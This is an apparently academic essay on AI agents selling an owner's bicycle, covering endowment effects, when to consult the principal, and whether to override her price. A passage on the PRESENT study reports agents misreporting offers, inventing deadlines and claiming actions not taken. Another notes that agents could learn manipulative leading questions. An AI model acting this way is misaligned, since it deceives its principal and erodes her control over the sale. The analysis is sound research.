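The agent could look at people who resemble Maya but choose consistently at $70, and assume that she wants what they want. This works only if consistent and inconsistent people have the same preferences once the agent adjusts for observable differences. In data on workplace pensions, Goldin and Reck found that employees' sensitivity to the default was strongly related to whether they wanted to join. Owners who choose consistently at $70 may also be unusual, for example because they care a great deal about cycling or not at all.

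Their central assumption can also fail. If Maya wrongly believes that her type of bicycle has a dangerous fault, she will be eager to sell hers and unwilling to buy another, so her choices will be consistent but mistaken. The method applies only if owning the bicycle does not change what she wants. Goldin and Reck point out that someone who picks hot chocolate in winter and ice cream in summer is not responding to a frame, because the season changes their preference. If ownership has made Maya fond of her bicycle, her buying and selling prices may each reflect what she wants at the time, and neither would need correcting.

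### Using her reasons

Maya's reason for her price, such as "they go for $100", could help the agent decide which model to use. But people's accounts of their own reasoning change too. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1974 study by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky in which some participants reversed their judgement after hearing an argument about which of two answers was rational. They also cite evidence that people tend to overlook their own biases.

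Her reason is more useful as a prediction that the agent can test. If the $100 determines her minimum, good evidence that such bicycles sell for $70 should lower it. If she believes the evidence and still wants $80, the agent should give less weight to her explanation, even if she offered it sincerely. This test can show what affects her minimum, but not whether it should.

### Why an average correction fails individuals

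Even when an agent has little information about Maya, dividing her selling price by a typical ratio of WTA to WTP is probably a poor way to estimate her buying price. In lottery-ticket surveys, Chapman and colleagues found a correlation of −0.11 between people's selling and buying prices after correcting for noise in the answers.

The average ratio also describes few individuals well. In these surveys, the mean ratio of selling to buying price was 2.07, but the median was 1.18. About 30 percent of people would pay more for a ticket than they would sell it for. Many of them did so for both of the tickets they priced, which suggests that carelessness was not the only cause. Dividing every selling price by 2.07 would underestimate most people's buying prices, and for this 30 percent it would lower an estimate that should be raised.

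The two prices were more closely correlated in some groups, at 0.16 among students at the University of Pittsburgh and 0.32 among people in the top 5 percent on a short intelligence test. Chapman and colleagues also combined five earlier studies, with 790 participants, and found a correlation of 0.13. All of these correlations are too weak for the correction to work.

Measuring each owner's loss aversion may not help the agent tailor the correction. Chapman and colleagues found no sign that people who were more loss-averse in gambles had a larger gap between their selling and buying prices. They used lottery tickets so that both measures would concern money, since a person might mind losing a mug but not cash. The evidence for physical objects is mixed. They cite a German study by Simon Gächter, Eric Johnson and Andreas Herrmann that found a link, but Fehr and Kübler's survey of the German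 population did not.

Selling prices predicted other selling prices much better. In the surveys, people who asked a lot for one ticket also tended to ask a lot for the other. Their selling prices were also closely related to the sure sums they would accept in place of other gambles, a task that resembles selling. Buying prices were related to a separate group of tasks in which people gave up a sure sum for a gamble. An agent estimating the least Maya would take for her bicycle should therefore give more weight to offers she has refused, and to her sales of similar things, than to what she has paid as a buyer.

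## Valuations that change during the negotiation, and when to consult the principal

Suppose Maya tells her agent on Monday that she wants at least $90 for her bicycle. By Thursday, a buyer has made three offers and withdrawn one, and Maya has read a message about each. The lowest price she would accept may have changed, because bargaining can affect how much people want the things they bargain over. The agent has to decide whether to ask her again, and asking may also change her price.

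### How bids and offers become reference points

In an auction with rising bids, someone who holds the highest bid for days may start to think of the item as already hers, so that being outbid feels like losing it. Heyman, Orhun and Ariely (2004), in *Auction fever*, call this quasi-endowment. They ran two experimental auctions, one with hypothetical bids and one with real money, and found that quasi-endowment and the presence of opponents both influenced bids and could lead people to overbid. Another paper titled *Auction Fever* compares auction formats in an experiment where bidders had only a rough idea of what a hypothetical good was worth to them. Bids were higher in rising auctions than in one-shot auctions, a pattern the paper calls auction fever, and it suggests much the same cause.

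Under the forced-exchange formula, Maya's buying price could rise from $40 to $60 if leading the auction convinced her that she had an even chance of getting the bicycle. The Swiss experiments suggest a smaller effect, although several days in the lead might affect her more than an announced probability would. An agent that bids for her and writes "You're winning" every morning could therefore lead her to raise the limit she gave it.

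Bargaining over several terms may have a similar effect. Gimpel's *Endogenous Preferences in Multi-Issue Bargaining* describes a negotiator who compares each proposal, term by term, with what the other side has already offered. Once the other side has offered a term, she feels entitled to it, even though nobody has agreed to anything.

For example, a buyer offers Maya $95 and says he will collect the bicycle. He then offers $105 if she brings it to him, a trip she would normally make for $8. By that measure, the second offer is $2 better for her. But if she already sees collection as part of the deal, giving it up is a loss. With her loss multiple of 1.5, she would want at least $12 more to make the trip, so she would turn down the second offer. An agent relying on the $8 figure it learned before the bargaining began would accept it.

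In Gimpel's model, a negotiator can reject a proposal she would originally have preferred to the one she has just made. Her reference point may move only part of the way towards the latest proposal, so a term that has been on offer for a week could matter more than one the buyer mentioned an hour ago.

Gimpel tested the idea in April 2005 with 42 students in Karlsruhe, Germany. Each student bargained online with a software landlord over an apartment's rent, elevator and balcony. The landlord included an elevator in every offer to one group and in no offer to a second. It did the same with the balcony for two other groups. A second landlord then offered everyone the same contract, and the students said how much lower the monthly rent would have to be for them to give up the elevator or the balcony.

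| Landlord's offers | Students | Rent cut wanted for the elevator | Rent cut wanted for the balcony |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always an elevator | 13 | 12.9 | 10.7 |
| Never an elevator | 14 | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| Always a balcony | 7 | 28.5 | 31.3 |
| Never a balcony | 8 | 15.2 | 3.9 |

Students who had repeatedly received offers with an elevator wanted more than twice as much compensation to give it up as students who had not. For the balcony, the difference was eightfold. Both differences were statistically significant, but the differences for the other feature were not.

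However, the groups were very small, and the only payment was a €50 prize draw that did not depend on anyone's choices. The elevator column also shows that random differences between small groups can evidently be as large as the effect Gimpel was looking for. Students in the two balcony groups wanted more for an elevator than students who saw one in every offer, even though they saw one in only some of theirs. The experiment makes it plausible that reference points shift, but provides little evidence of how much.

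Records from real users of a negotiation support system called Inspire also suggest that preferences can change during bargaining. Gimpel cites an analysis by Cray and Kersten, who compared agreements with the preferences that users had stated beforehand. Judged by those preferences, 60 percent of the agreements could have been improved for at least one side without hurting the other. When the system proposed such improvements, only 21 percent of the negotiators were willing to accept them. The others may have changed their preferences during the bargaining, but they may also have been tired of negotiating or unwilling to admit that they could have done better.

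People's opinions of an offer can also depend on who made it. In *Dynamic Valuation* (2004), Curhan, Neale and Ross had people play a student and a financial aid officer negotiating the terms of a loan face to face. Participants came to like the proposals they had made or eventually accepted. The officers also came to think less of the proposals they received, although the students did not. These effects and the rate of agreement changed when participants rated the proposals beforehand or talked briefly before the first offer.

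If Maya reacts as the loan officers did, an offer of $95 will look worse to her because the buyer suggested it. She might like the price better if her agent had named it first, though the experiment did not test whether people come to like proposals that someone else makes for them.

Gimpel recommends that a support system ask for its user's preferences again before it suggests an improved deal. If the preferences have changed only temporarily, the system should wait a good while after the bargaining ends. For Maya's agent, this means an old floor is less reliable after a long exchange of offers than after a short one.

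### When a question is worth the interruption

Asking again takes Maya's time, and the buyer may lose interest while the agent waits. The usual rule is to ask when the expected gain from the answer outweighs these drawbacks.

Suppose the buyer offers $70, and the agent estimates that Maya's floor is equally likely to be $50 or $90. If it accepts without asking, she is $20 better off in one case and $20 worse off in the other, so her average gain is $0, the same as if it refuses. If it asks and she answers truthfully, it accepts only when her floor is $50. She then gains $20 half the time, or $10 on average. The agent should therefore ask unless she would pay more than $10 to avoid the interruption.

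The value of the question depends on the offer. The table gives Maya's average gain for several offers under the same uncertainty about her floor.

| Offer | Accept without asking | Refuse | Ask first | Value of asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $45 | −$25 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| $60 | −$10 | $0 | $5 | $5 |
| $70 | $0 | $0 | $10 | $10 |
| $80 | $10 | $0 | $15 | $5 |
| $95 | $25 | $0 | $25 | $0 |

The agent can decide on offers of $45 and $95 without consulting the principal. It should consult the principal only about offers between the two possible floors, especially those near the middle.

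A question is also worth less when the agent is fairly sure of the answer. If it thinks there is a 90 percent chance that her floor is $50, accepting $70 without asking is worth $16 and asking is worth $18, so asking adds only $2. An unreliable answer also makes the question worth less. With even odds on the two floors, the question is worth $10 if the answer is always right and $5 if it is right three times out of four. At the same odds, if the answer is always right but one buyer in five walks away during the wait, the question is worth $8.

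An agent often has several possible deals to ask about. Baarslag and Gerding (2015), in *Optimal Incremental Preference Elicitation during Negotiation*, worked out which one it should ask about first. For each deal, their agent has an estimate of how much the user would value it and of how likely the other side is to accept it. It gives the deal an index, z, that solves

E[max(x − z, 0)] = c,

where x is the uncertain value of pursuing the deal, c is the cost of asking about it and E stands for the average over everything x might be. The index is the value of a sure alternative at which asking would only just be worthwhile. The agent asks about the deal with the highest index, adds the answer to what it knows, and stops when its best known option is worth more than every remaining index. The economist Martin Weitzman proved in 1979 that this rule is the best possible for someone deciding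 which of several closed boxes to pay to open, and Baarslag and Gerding showed that their problem has the same form.

For Maya's $70 offer, x is either $20 or −$20, and the equation gives z = 20 − 2c. Refusing is worth $0, so the agent should ask whenever z is above zero, which again means whenever the cost c is below $10.

Baarslag and Gerding give the example of an agent that buys software for a user called Alice. Values run from 0 to 1, ending without a deal is worth 0.2, and each question to Alice subtracts 0.2. The first package could be worth anything from 0 to 1, and the second is worth between 0.4 and 0.6. The third is worth between 0.8 and 0.9, but the supplier has only a 50 percent chance of agreeing to it. Their indexes are 0.37, 0.30 and 0.325. The agent should therefore ask about the first package, even though the second has the same average value, because a very high answer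 would settle the choice and a low one would lose only the 0.2 for asking.

In simulations of 200 negotiation scenarios, this rule did better than the other questioning strategies that Baarslag and Gerding tried. Baarslag and Kaisers (2017), in *The Value of Information in Automated Negotiation*, extended the approach to choosing which questions are worth asking. By 2020, questioning the user had become a competition task. According to *Baseline Strategies for the ANAC Automated Negotiation League*, agents in that year's league started with a partial ranking of possible deals and could take a penalty to ask their simulated users for more information while they bargained.

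### When the question changes the floor

Two assumptions in Baarslag and Gerding's model are a problem for an owner like Maya. In the model, the agent knows from the start how much the user values having no deal, but Maya's agent is still trying to find this out. The model also treats every answer as certain, so a question reveals the user's value without affecting it.

Suppose instead that the agent writes, "Good news, we have a buyer at $70. Shall I close the sale?" If Maya's floor is $50, she says yes. If her floor is $90, the message leads her to think of the bicycle as nearly sold, and her floor drops to $60, as it did when ownership and expectation had equal weight, so she also says yes.

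The question was worthless when measured by the floors she had before the message. She gains $20 half the time and loses $20 half the time, just as if the agent had accepted without asking. When measured by the floors she has afterwards, she gains $20 or $10, an average of $15, so the leading question looks better than the truthful answer, which was worth $10. An agent that judged its questions by how satisfied owners were with the resulting sales could learn to ask leading ones.

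A question can also raise Maya's floor. If the agent asks, "Are you ready to part with it for $70?", a floor of $50 might rise to $80. Maya would then refuse the $70 whichever floor she started with, so interrupting her would achieve nothing.

The rule for consulting doesn't settle which of Maya's floors the agent should count. To find out how often this problem arises, a developer could randomly assign some owners to state their floor before any offer arrives and others to state it after hearing about an offer of $70. If the second group's floors cluster just below or just above $70, the offer is probably shaping their answers. The agent should then rely more on what owners say before bargaining and treat a sudden yes to $70 as weaker evidence of a low floor.

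### What changes when the user takes part

*Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (Pan, Lyu and colleagues, October 2026) tests how a user's availability affects an agent. Its framework, PRESENT, covers 11,200 negotiations in seven games, including the sale of a bicycle. The study used eight models: Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Flash, GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-5.6 Terra, Qwen3.6 Plus, Qwen3.7 Plus and Qwen3.8 Flash. In each negotiation, the same model bargained for both sides.

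In the basic version, each agent read a description of its user's preferences and bargained alone. In another version, one agent talked with its user, played by GPT-5.6 Terra, before bargaining. The agent could also consult the user during the bargaining, and the user had to approve the final deal. The user could not see the agents' messages to each other.

Agents with an active user earned 13.7 percent more on average. Earnings rose 36 percent in a simple buying and selling game and 12 percent in the bicycle sale, but did not clearly change in two games about dividing several kinds of goods. The increase also varied by model, from 19 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5 to a statistically uncertain 1.7 percent for Claude Sonnet 5.

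Pan and colleagues made some users less active to see where the gain came from. When the user answered every message with a line such as "I'll leave it to you", the gain disappeared. When the user took part in the opening conversation and then went passive, the gain was 7.0 percent, about half of the full gain. On a smaller set of models and games, the opening conversation accounted for more than three quarters of the gain.

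This is weak evidence for asking an owner about her floor, because the agents with no user to consult already knew the exact preferences they represented. In a further test, agents that had both the full preferences and a user gained as much as agents that had to learn the preferences by asking. The users must have supplied something else, probably bargaining advice. In one published transcript, the user tells the agent to open with a strong proposal and keep the numbers private. Agents with users also made smaller concessions in six of the seven games and averaged 5.0 offers per negotiation, compared with 2.9 for agents without users. When the two sides bargain only over a price, one side's gain from firmness is the other's loss, so some of the benefit might disappear if both agents had users.

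Agents with users also misrepresented their users' preferences more often. They presented a flexible preference as a fixed demand in 17 percent of negotiations, up from 3 percent. One user described a target as "a strong target, not a hard minimum", but the agent told the other side that it was non-negotiable.

In 14.3 percent of the negotiations, the agent misbehaved towards its own user. It misreported the bargaining or left out an important alternative in 13 percent, claimed to have done something it had not in 3.3 percent, and invented urgency in 2.5 percent. One agent told its user it would finalise the deal unless the user objected within two minutes, although the game had no time limit. Another said the seller would not lower the price, though the seller had never said so.

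Claude Haiku 4.5 misbehaved towards its user in 50 percent of negotiations, Claude Sonnet 5 in 16 percent and GPT-5.6 Terra in 1.6 percent. Without Claude Haiku 4.5, the average would be about 9 percent. These rates are good approximations, because another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, identified the misbehaviour and mostly agreed with a researcher's labels for 20 negotiations.

False reports did not help the agents win better deals, so they look more like errors than tactics. False reports still occurred in 8.6 percent of negotiations with passive users. Removing the user's final approval reduced them from 13.4 to 4.3 percent in the smaller set, probably because the agent described offers less often. But without final approval, the user also can't reject a bad deal.

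One published example shows the value of that chance. The other side had offered an agent's user two hats, but the agent reported the offer as two hats and a ball, and the user approved it. When the agent noticed the mismatch, it blamed the system and asked the user to confirm the wrong version. The game software had attached the true terms to the request, and the user refused them.

### Why a false report does more harm to an owner like Maya

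The users in PRESENT had fixed preferences, so accurate final terms could undo the effect of a false report. The same would be true of an owner whose floor was always $90. If her agent told her that a buyer had offered $95 when he had offered $80, she would approve the sale but refuse once she saw the true price.

Maya's floor can change while she believes the report. If a day of expecting to sell for $95 lowers it to $76, the cautious estimate from the forced-exchange results, she will still accept when the agent corrects the price to $80, because the correction doesn't restore her earlier floor.

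A false deadline could affect her in a similar way, because it gives her less time to think of reasons to keep the bicycle. If the agent mentions the money first, she may never get to those reasons. An agent that learns from her choices would then record her acceptance as evidence that she will sell her things for less than she says, and might use that evidence in her next sale.

So Maya needs protection earlier than the users in PRESENT did. Showing her the exact terms when she approves a deal prevents her from agreeing to the wrong one, but by then she may already have formed a wrong expectation, which only accurate messages throughout the bargaining can prevent.

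### Advice, coaching or full delegation

An agent could avoid these problems by consulting its principal less, and there is some evidence that people earn more when they leave the bargaining to AI. In *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, February 2026), 243 people traded coloured chips in groups of three. Each player had private cash values for the chips. Everyone played three games, each with a different kind of help from Gemini 2.5 Flash, and could ignore the help on any turn.

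The adviser recommended a move, which the player could change. The coach commented on a move the player had drafted. The delegate moved for the player, who could read its reasons but could not stop the move. Afterwards, the players said which kind of help they would choose if they played again. Zhu and colleagues compared each group's gains with those of earlier groups that had played without AI and achieved 54 percent of the largest possible gain.

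| Kind of help | Players who would choose it again | Change in the group's share of possible gains |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser | 44% | +0.6 points |
| Coach | 15% | +2.6 points |
| Delegate | 19% | +8.4 points |
| None | 21% | comparison group |

Players liked the adviser best, often because it left them in control, but groups earned most when they had access to the delegate. This advantage is uncertain because it is statistically significant on its own but not after correcting for the three comparisons. It also went more to the group as a whole than to the players who delegated. In games with a delegate available, players who never used it to make an offer did slightly better than those who did.

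Zhu and colleagues think players with an adviser or a coach made poor use of good suggestions. Players who asked the adviser for an offer changed it 29 percent of the time, more often making the trade smaller than larger. Only 31 percent of players revised their own offers after hearing from the coach. Time pressure may have contributed, because the model took more than ten seconds of each 60-second turn to respond, which left players less time to consider its advice, whereas the delegate needed no time from the player.

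The chips, like the tokens in the mug markets, also had fixed cash values. The model knew these values, so a player who changed a suggestion told it nothing new about what she wanted. When Maya changes a suggested price for her bicycle, she may be telling the agent something new about what she wants. The result therefore supports delegating the tactics of a sale, but gives much weaker support for letting an agent decide what the bicycle is worth to her.

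As a compromise, Zhu and colleagues propose a veto window: the agent announces a deal and completes it unless the user objects in time. This would keep most of the speed of delegation. But the owners who could veto a swap of lottery tickets mostly let it go ahead, and silence from Maya might mean only that she had not read the message. A veto window suits offers clearly above her floor. For an offer of $70, when her floor might be $50 or $90, the agent should wait for her answer.

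### What a neutral report of an offer contains

When the agent does consult Maya about the $70, it could write: "The buyer offers $70 in cash and will collect the bicycle. You can have the $70 or keep the bicycle. He has not set a deadline, and there is no other offer at the moment. I will not accept or refuse until you reply."

Ordinary software should copy the price and terms from the record of the offer into the message, because a model that summarises them can get them wrong. The message should describe both outcomes in equally plain words, without calling the offer good news or the sale a loss, and without predicting what the buyer will do next. If the buyer has set a deadline, the agent should quote him, and if he has not, it should say so. The agent should also mention any other offer that is still open, since leaving one out can mislead the principal as badly as a wrong price.

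It is harder to decide how to present some true facts to Maya. If another buyer offered $80 yesterday and then withdrew, that offer is evidence of what people will pay, but it may also make $70 feel like a loss of $10. The agent could keep the offer in a history that Maya can open, since she can no longer accept it. Her earlier minimum raises a similar problem. If she said $90 on Monday and told the agent to enforce it, the agent should refuse $70 without consulting her. If the agent wants to know whether her minimum has changed, repeating the $90 will encourage her to stick to it, so the agent should ask for her current minimum first and then point out any difference from Monday's.

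Maya still reads this message as an owner deciding whether to sell, so it cannot remove the effect of ownership on her price. It can avoid adding to that effect, which a developer can check by showing half of the owners "You can have the $70 or keep the bicycle" and the other half "You can keep the bicycle or have the $70". If one group accepts the $70 noticeably more often, the wording is still influencing the decision.

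## Whether the agent should correct the owner's valuation

If Maya's agent reports a $70 offer for her bicycle without comment, she is free to repeat that she wants $90. If the agent has reason to think that this figure is a mistake, it could tell her what similar bicycles have sold for. It could also reframe the question by asking whether she would rather have the bicycle or $70. Or it could sell for $70 without asking her. People might call any of these a correction, but only the last takes the decision away from Maya.

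### A fact, a new frame or a different number

Giving the owner facts is the easiest kind of correction to defend. When Weaver and Frederick truthfully told candy owners about a cheaper shop, the owners lowered their own prices without being overridden. The agent can still mislead Maya by choosing which facts to give. It could give her a false impression by truthfully mentioning three sales at $70 and leaving out one at $110.

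A new frame gives Maya no information, so it is less clear why her second answer should replace her first, though the frame can still help her think. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, recount how the statistician Leonard Savage found that his preferences between two pairs of gambles broke a rule in his own theory of rational choice. He rewrote all four gambles as draws from the same 100 numbered tickets and, on reflection, changed his preferences to fit the theory. Maya might likewise change her mind after seeing the sale as a choice between a bicycle and $70, or she might consider both questions and keep her $90 valuation.

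When the agent acts on a number Maya did not give, it uses a corrected valuation, meaning a figure that replaces the principal's own because the agent judges hers to contain an error. The argument for allowing this runs as follows:

1. Maya would sell the bicycle for no less than $90 but would buy it for no more than $40.
2. Owning the bicycle does not change what it does for her.
3. So at least one of her prices is a mistake.
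4. An agent should serve her interests, not her mistakes.
5. So her agent may sell the bicycle for less than $90.

The argument doesn't show that Maya's selling price is the mistake. If the mistake is the $40 she would pay as a buyer, she should be willing to pay more when she buys bicycles, and her selling price needs no correction. Weaver and Frederick consider buying prices the better measure of value, but an owner knows her own bicycle better than a shopper would.

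The agent also needs evidence that Maya's own buying and selling prices differ. It usually has only her selling price, and in the lottery-ticket surveys many people's buying prices were higher than their selling prices.

### Whether the loss is real

A bicycle carries Maya to work equally well whether she has owned it for a day or a year. But if selling it would make her miserable for a month, that misery is a real consequence of the sale, and she is not making a mistake by asking for a higher price because of it. Nor is she making a mistake if she asks for more because she learned to ride on it with her father.

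Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, suggest separating what a person gets from how she chooses it by asking what would change if somebody else made the decision. Maya would miss her bicycle on Monday morning whoever had sold it, so that feeling belongs to the outcome. Her fear of blaming herself for a bad decision might disappear if someone else decided, so it belongs to the choice. On this test, an agent has more reason to set aside the regret that Arlen and Tontrup describe than to set aside the loss itself.

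The loss might still hurt less than she expects. *Loss Aversion Is an Affective Forecasting Error* (Kermer, Driver-Linn and colleagues, 2006) compared how people expected to feel with how they felt. In one experiment, 54 people either played a card-guessing game or watched a computer play it. Players started with $5 and ended either $4 up or $4 down. The watchers predicted that losing would lower their mood more than winning would raise it. The players who lost were much less unhappy than the watchers predicted, and over the next two minutes the winners were no happier than the losers.

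In the other experiment, 51 students received $5 and then tossed a coin to win another $5 or lose $3. They expected the $3 loss to affect them more than the $5 gain. Students who lost felt better than they had predicted, both immediately and ten minutes later, while those who won had predicted their feelings accurately. Some students also wrote down their thoughts. Among the losers in this group, 42 percent had expected to think about the $2 they would have left, but 75 percent did. In a separate test, 16 of 21 people refused to risk $3 on this toss, although they would have gained $1 on average.

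A later review by Sokol-Hessner and Rutledge (2018) likewise reports that people's happiness after gains and losses is unrelated to the loss aversion in their choices. This seriously challenges the idea that loss-averse people are simply protecting themselves from pain.

In the earlier model, selling the bicycle for $70 is good for Maya only if the pain she predicts is at least one and a half times what she would feel. She expects the loss to feel as bad as $120, so the sale is worth only $20 to her, compared with $60 for keeping the bicycle. If the loss turns out to feel like only $80, the sale is worth 70 + 70 − 80 = $60, and she is no worse off. If losing the bicycle hurts no more than an equal gain pleases, as Kermer and colleagues' results suggest for small sums, her lowest sensible price is $60, so a sale at $55 would still leave her worse off.

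These results are hard to apply to a bicycle because neither experiment tested the loss of something people rely on, such as their transport to work. The students lost a few dollars that an experimenter had just given them, and they could console themselves with what remained. Kermer and colleagues acknowledge that this made the loss easy to rationalise. They also accept that some losses may hurt more than equal gains please, though they cite studies in which people overestimated the pain of much larger setbacks, such as losing a job. The evidence gives an agent a good reason to tell Maya that people often get over a loss faster than they expect, but the agent cannot use it to calculate how much to lower her price.

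### Why two conflicting prices need not contain a mistake

Even if Maya's prices do conflict and ownership makes no difference to what she gets, Bernheim and Rangel would not conclude that one price must be wrong. Under the cautious rule they propose, one option is better for a person than another only if she never chooses the other when both are available. The way the question is put does not count as part of the option. The rule gives these results for Maya, using the values of $90, $60 and $40 from the loss-aversion example.

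| Sum of money | If asked to sell | If asked to choose | If asked to buy | Which is better for her? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $30 | Bicycle | Bicycle | Bicycle | Bicycle |
| $50 | Bicycle | Bicycle | Money | Unranked |
| $70 | Bicycle | Money | Money | Unranked |
| $100 | Money | Money | Money | Money |

Every sum in her frame-dependent range, from $40 to $90, is unranked. Strictly, only selling and choosing offer her the same outcomes, and her answers in those two frames conflict for sums between $60 and $90. But the purchase is small enough that her buying price can extend the range down to $40.

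Bernheim and Rangel also use the rule to calculate compensation. If a neighbour wrecked Maya's bicycle, more than $90 would certainly compensate her and less than $40 certainly would not, but her choices don't show whether $70 would be enough. They prove that the two limits get closer as the conflict between a person's choices shrinks. If Maya's prices were $66 and $64, an agent could ignore the gap.

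They also prove that no other rule can rank more options without overruling some of the person's choices. An agent that claims to know that $70 is better for Maya than the bicycle therefore has to disregard her answer as a seller, and needs a reason for doing so.

One acceptable reason for the agent to correct Maya's valuation is that she misunderstood her options. Bernheim and Rangel would set aside a choice if the person overlooked something, forgot it or wrongly predicted the consequences, and chose differently when that problem was absent. Their example is American visitors to Britain who step into the road after looking only to the left. Stepping out doesn't show that they want to be hit by a car. Maya's refusal of $70 could be a similar mistake if she wrongly believes that another buyer will soon pay $140. Wrongly predicting how painful the sale would be could also qualify, but the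 agent would need evidence that Maya herself is overestimating the pain.

Under the rule, both keeping the bicycle and selling it for $70 are acceptable, so an agent that sold it could reply that, by Bernheim and Rangel's standard, it had done Maya no definite harm. To object to the sale, we need a reason why the decision was hers to make.

### Whether a true price lies beneath the bias

Some economists would go further and try to calculate what Maya would want if she were unbiased. Infante and colleagues call this preference purification. They describe a method that Han Bleichrodt, José Luis Pinto-Prades and Peter Wakker proposed in 2001 for professionals who decide on a client's behalf, such as a doctor treating an unconscious patient. The doctor has the patient's earlier, inconsistent answers to a survey about risky treatments. The method fits a model with loss aversion and distorted probabilities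 to these answers, then removes both and uses what is left to make the decision.

For Maya, removing loss aversion means changing λ from 2 to 1. The formulas for her selling and buying prices then both give $60. However, another model fits her original two prices with a value of $40, so those prices alone don't establish that $60 is correct. The agent can also message Maya about the inconsistency, whereas the doctor can't question an unconscious patient. The method's inventors preferred to interview clients about their inconsistent answers where possible.

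Infante and colleagues object that there may be no purified price to find. They say the method assumes an "inner rational agent", a perfectly consistent reasoner trapped inside an ordinary human mind. Their example is Joe, who picks cake or fruit in a cafeteria depending on which is displayed more prominently. They imagine a SuperReasoner who has Joe's feelings but unlimited information, attention, intelligence and self-control. The SuperReasoner knows exactly how much healthier the fruit is and how much he would enjoy the cake, but this knowledge may not determine which is better overall. If it does not, he makes no reasoning error by choosing whichever is displayed more prominently.

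Even if Maya had the same powers and knew everything about her bicycle and its market, she could still be reluctant to sell it and unenthusiastic about buying another. If asked for her true price, she might only be able to give a range.

One reply from defenders of correction, which Sugden attributes to Cass Sunstein in *A response to six comments on The Community of Advantage*, is that the practical problems are too important, and many of the errors too obvious, to wait for a perfect definition of error. Infante and colleagues accept that some errors are obvious, such as when a customer pays one energy supplier more than another charges for the same amount of the same electricity. Similarly, Maya's agent should take $100 over $95 from an equally reliable buyer, whatever she said about the $95. But the disputed case is a choice between the bicycle and $70, rather than between two prices for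 the same product, so this reply does not help the agent with it.

Thoma (2021), in *On the possibility of an anti-paternalist behavioural welfare economics*, argues that economists can still defend Bernheim and Rangel's approach against the criticism if they rethink its purpose. In Sugden's account of her argument, a purified preference is the one a person would reach by reasoning well, with good information, from what she cares about now. She need not already have it. Sugden replies that what people care about can shift with momentary cues as easily as their choices do. For example, Maya cares a great deal about the bicycle while she is thinking about her rides to work, but about the $70 when her mind turns to rent.

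*In defense of behavioral welfare economics* (Bernheim, 2021) also answers the criticism. Sugden presents Bernheim's approach as treating only errors of fact or logic as mistakes and leaving people's basic judgements alone. In one of Bernheim's examples, Norma chooses a yellow box because she thinks it contains bananas. It contains pears, and she would have chosen the red box of apples if she had looked. Sugden agrees that correcting a mistake like this may be unobjectionable.

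Bernheim and Sugden disagree about harder cases. Bernheim and two colleagues asked people to value the same investment twice, described once by its final payment and once by its rate of return. When someone who did not understand compound interest gave two different values, the researchers treated the value for the final payment as correct. Sugden objects that neither description is more correct, and that failing a test of financial mathematics does not show which answer reflects what a person wants.

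Bernheim's narrower idea of a mistake is the most useful part of this debate for an agent. The agent can check a belief about bicycle prices against sales records, but it has no similar record for how much Maya should mind losing her bicycle. If she makes a factual error, the agent can tell her and ask again, so it rarely needs to guess what she would have said without the error.

### Who has the right to decide

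Even if the agent could prove that $90 was a mistake, that would not entitle it to ignore the figure. In the United States and England, the common law of agency requires human brokers to follow their principals' lawful instructions. A broker who thinks a client's minimum is foolish can say so, and can resign if the client insists on it, but has no authority to sell for less. The client may still be bound by such a sale if the buyer reasonably believed that the broker had that authority.

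Software has no legal duties, so any such duty would have to fall on the company that provides the agent, and the company might try to limit it in its terms of service. The reason for the rule still applies, because Maya handed over the work of finding a buyer but kept the decision about the lowest price by stating one.

Sugden's 2018 book, *The Community of Advantage*, gives a broader reason. He argues that individuals have reason to want markets and governments to give them more opportunities, whatever they later do with them. In his reply to critics, he compares this to choosing a pension at 30. A larger pension is better than a smaller one, even if you don't know whether you will spend it on a cruise, on care in old age or on a home for stray dogs. A financial adviser can recommend the larger one without judging what matters in your life.

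Maya's agent could work in the same way. Finding a buyer at $70 gives her a new opportunity, but closing the sale without asking uses up that opportunity and takes away her option of keeping the bicycle. On this view, the agent should bring her good offers and let her choose.

Sunstein objects that the kind of life people are able to have matters most, and that a choice isn't justified just because it is voluntary. This objection is strong when a choice could ruin someone, but it is weak here because Maya only risks keeping a bicycle she could have sold for $70. Bernheim and Rangel allow paternalism when nearly all of a person's choices are unreliable, as with severe dementia. Such a person needs a human guardian, but asking an unusually high price for a bicycle is no evidence that Maya needs one.

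Maya can also authorize the agent to correct her valuation. She might say, "I get sentimental about my things. If nobody offers $90 within a month, take anything above $65." An agent that then sells for $70 is following her instructions. The agent should confirm the lower limit in her own words, because a vague request to "be reasonable" would let it choose almost any price.

### The case for correction at its strongest

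An agent that defers to the owner's valuation can miss trades that would leave both sides better off. In the mug markets, four fifths of the expected trades never happened. If most of those owners would have been just as happy without their mugs, they turned down money for nothing, and buyers who wanted the mugs more went without. Maya may also have made up her $90 on the spot after seeing one optimistic advertisement, and it seems odd for an agent to defend such a figure as if it were a considered judgement.

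Some owners seek help overcoming their own reluctance to trade. In Arlen and Tontrup's lottery experiment, nearly half of the people who could hand the decision to an agent did so. Arlen and Tontrup call the reluctance a bias because it comes from the discomfort of deciding rather than from the result of the trade. They acknowledge that economists could count this discomfort as a real loss to the owner, which would make refusing to trade rational. Even then, the owner would be better off if someone could remove the discomfort and let her keep the gain from the trade.

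An agent could also justify a sale by arguing that it would benefit Maya on average. Suppose the agent believes the bicycle is worth either $60 or $90 to her, all things considered, and it cannot reach her before the buyer leaves. The table shows how sure it must be of the $60 figure for this argument to hold.

| Offer | Her gain if the bicycle is worth $60 | Her loss if it is worth $90 | Confidence in $60 needed to sell |
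|---|---|---|---|
| $65 | $5 | $25 | 83% |
| $70 | $10 | $20 | 67% |
| $80 | $20 | $10 | 33% |
| $85 | $25 | $5 | 17% |

At $85, even a modest suspicion that her price is too high would favour selling. An agent that never goes below a stated floor will therefore sometimes refuse sales that would probably have been good for its principal.

This is the best argument for having the agent act on a different valuation, but it supports asking the owner's permission in advance more than acting without it. Arlen and Tontrup's participants chose to use an agent, nearly all of them predicted what it would do, and they could veto the result. Bernheim and Rangel would add that choosing to delegate is just another choice made under its own conditions, so it cannot prove which of Maya's prices is the true one. Her choice does show that she has agreed to let someone else decide.

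The argument from averages is much weaker when the agent can reach Maya. If she knows about the offer and the recent sales and still refuses $80, ignorance of the market no longer explains her price, so the agent should be less confident that the bicycle is worth only $60 to her.

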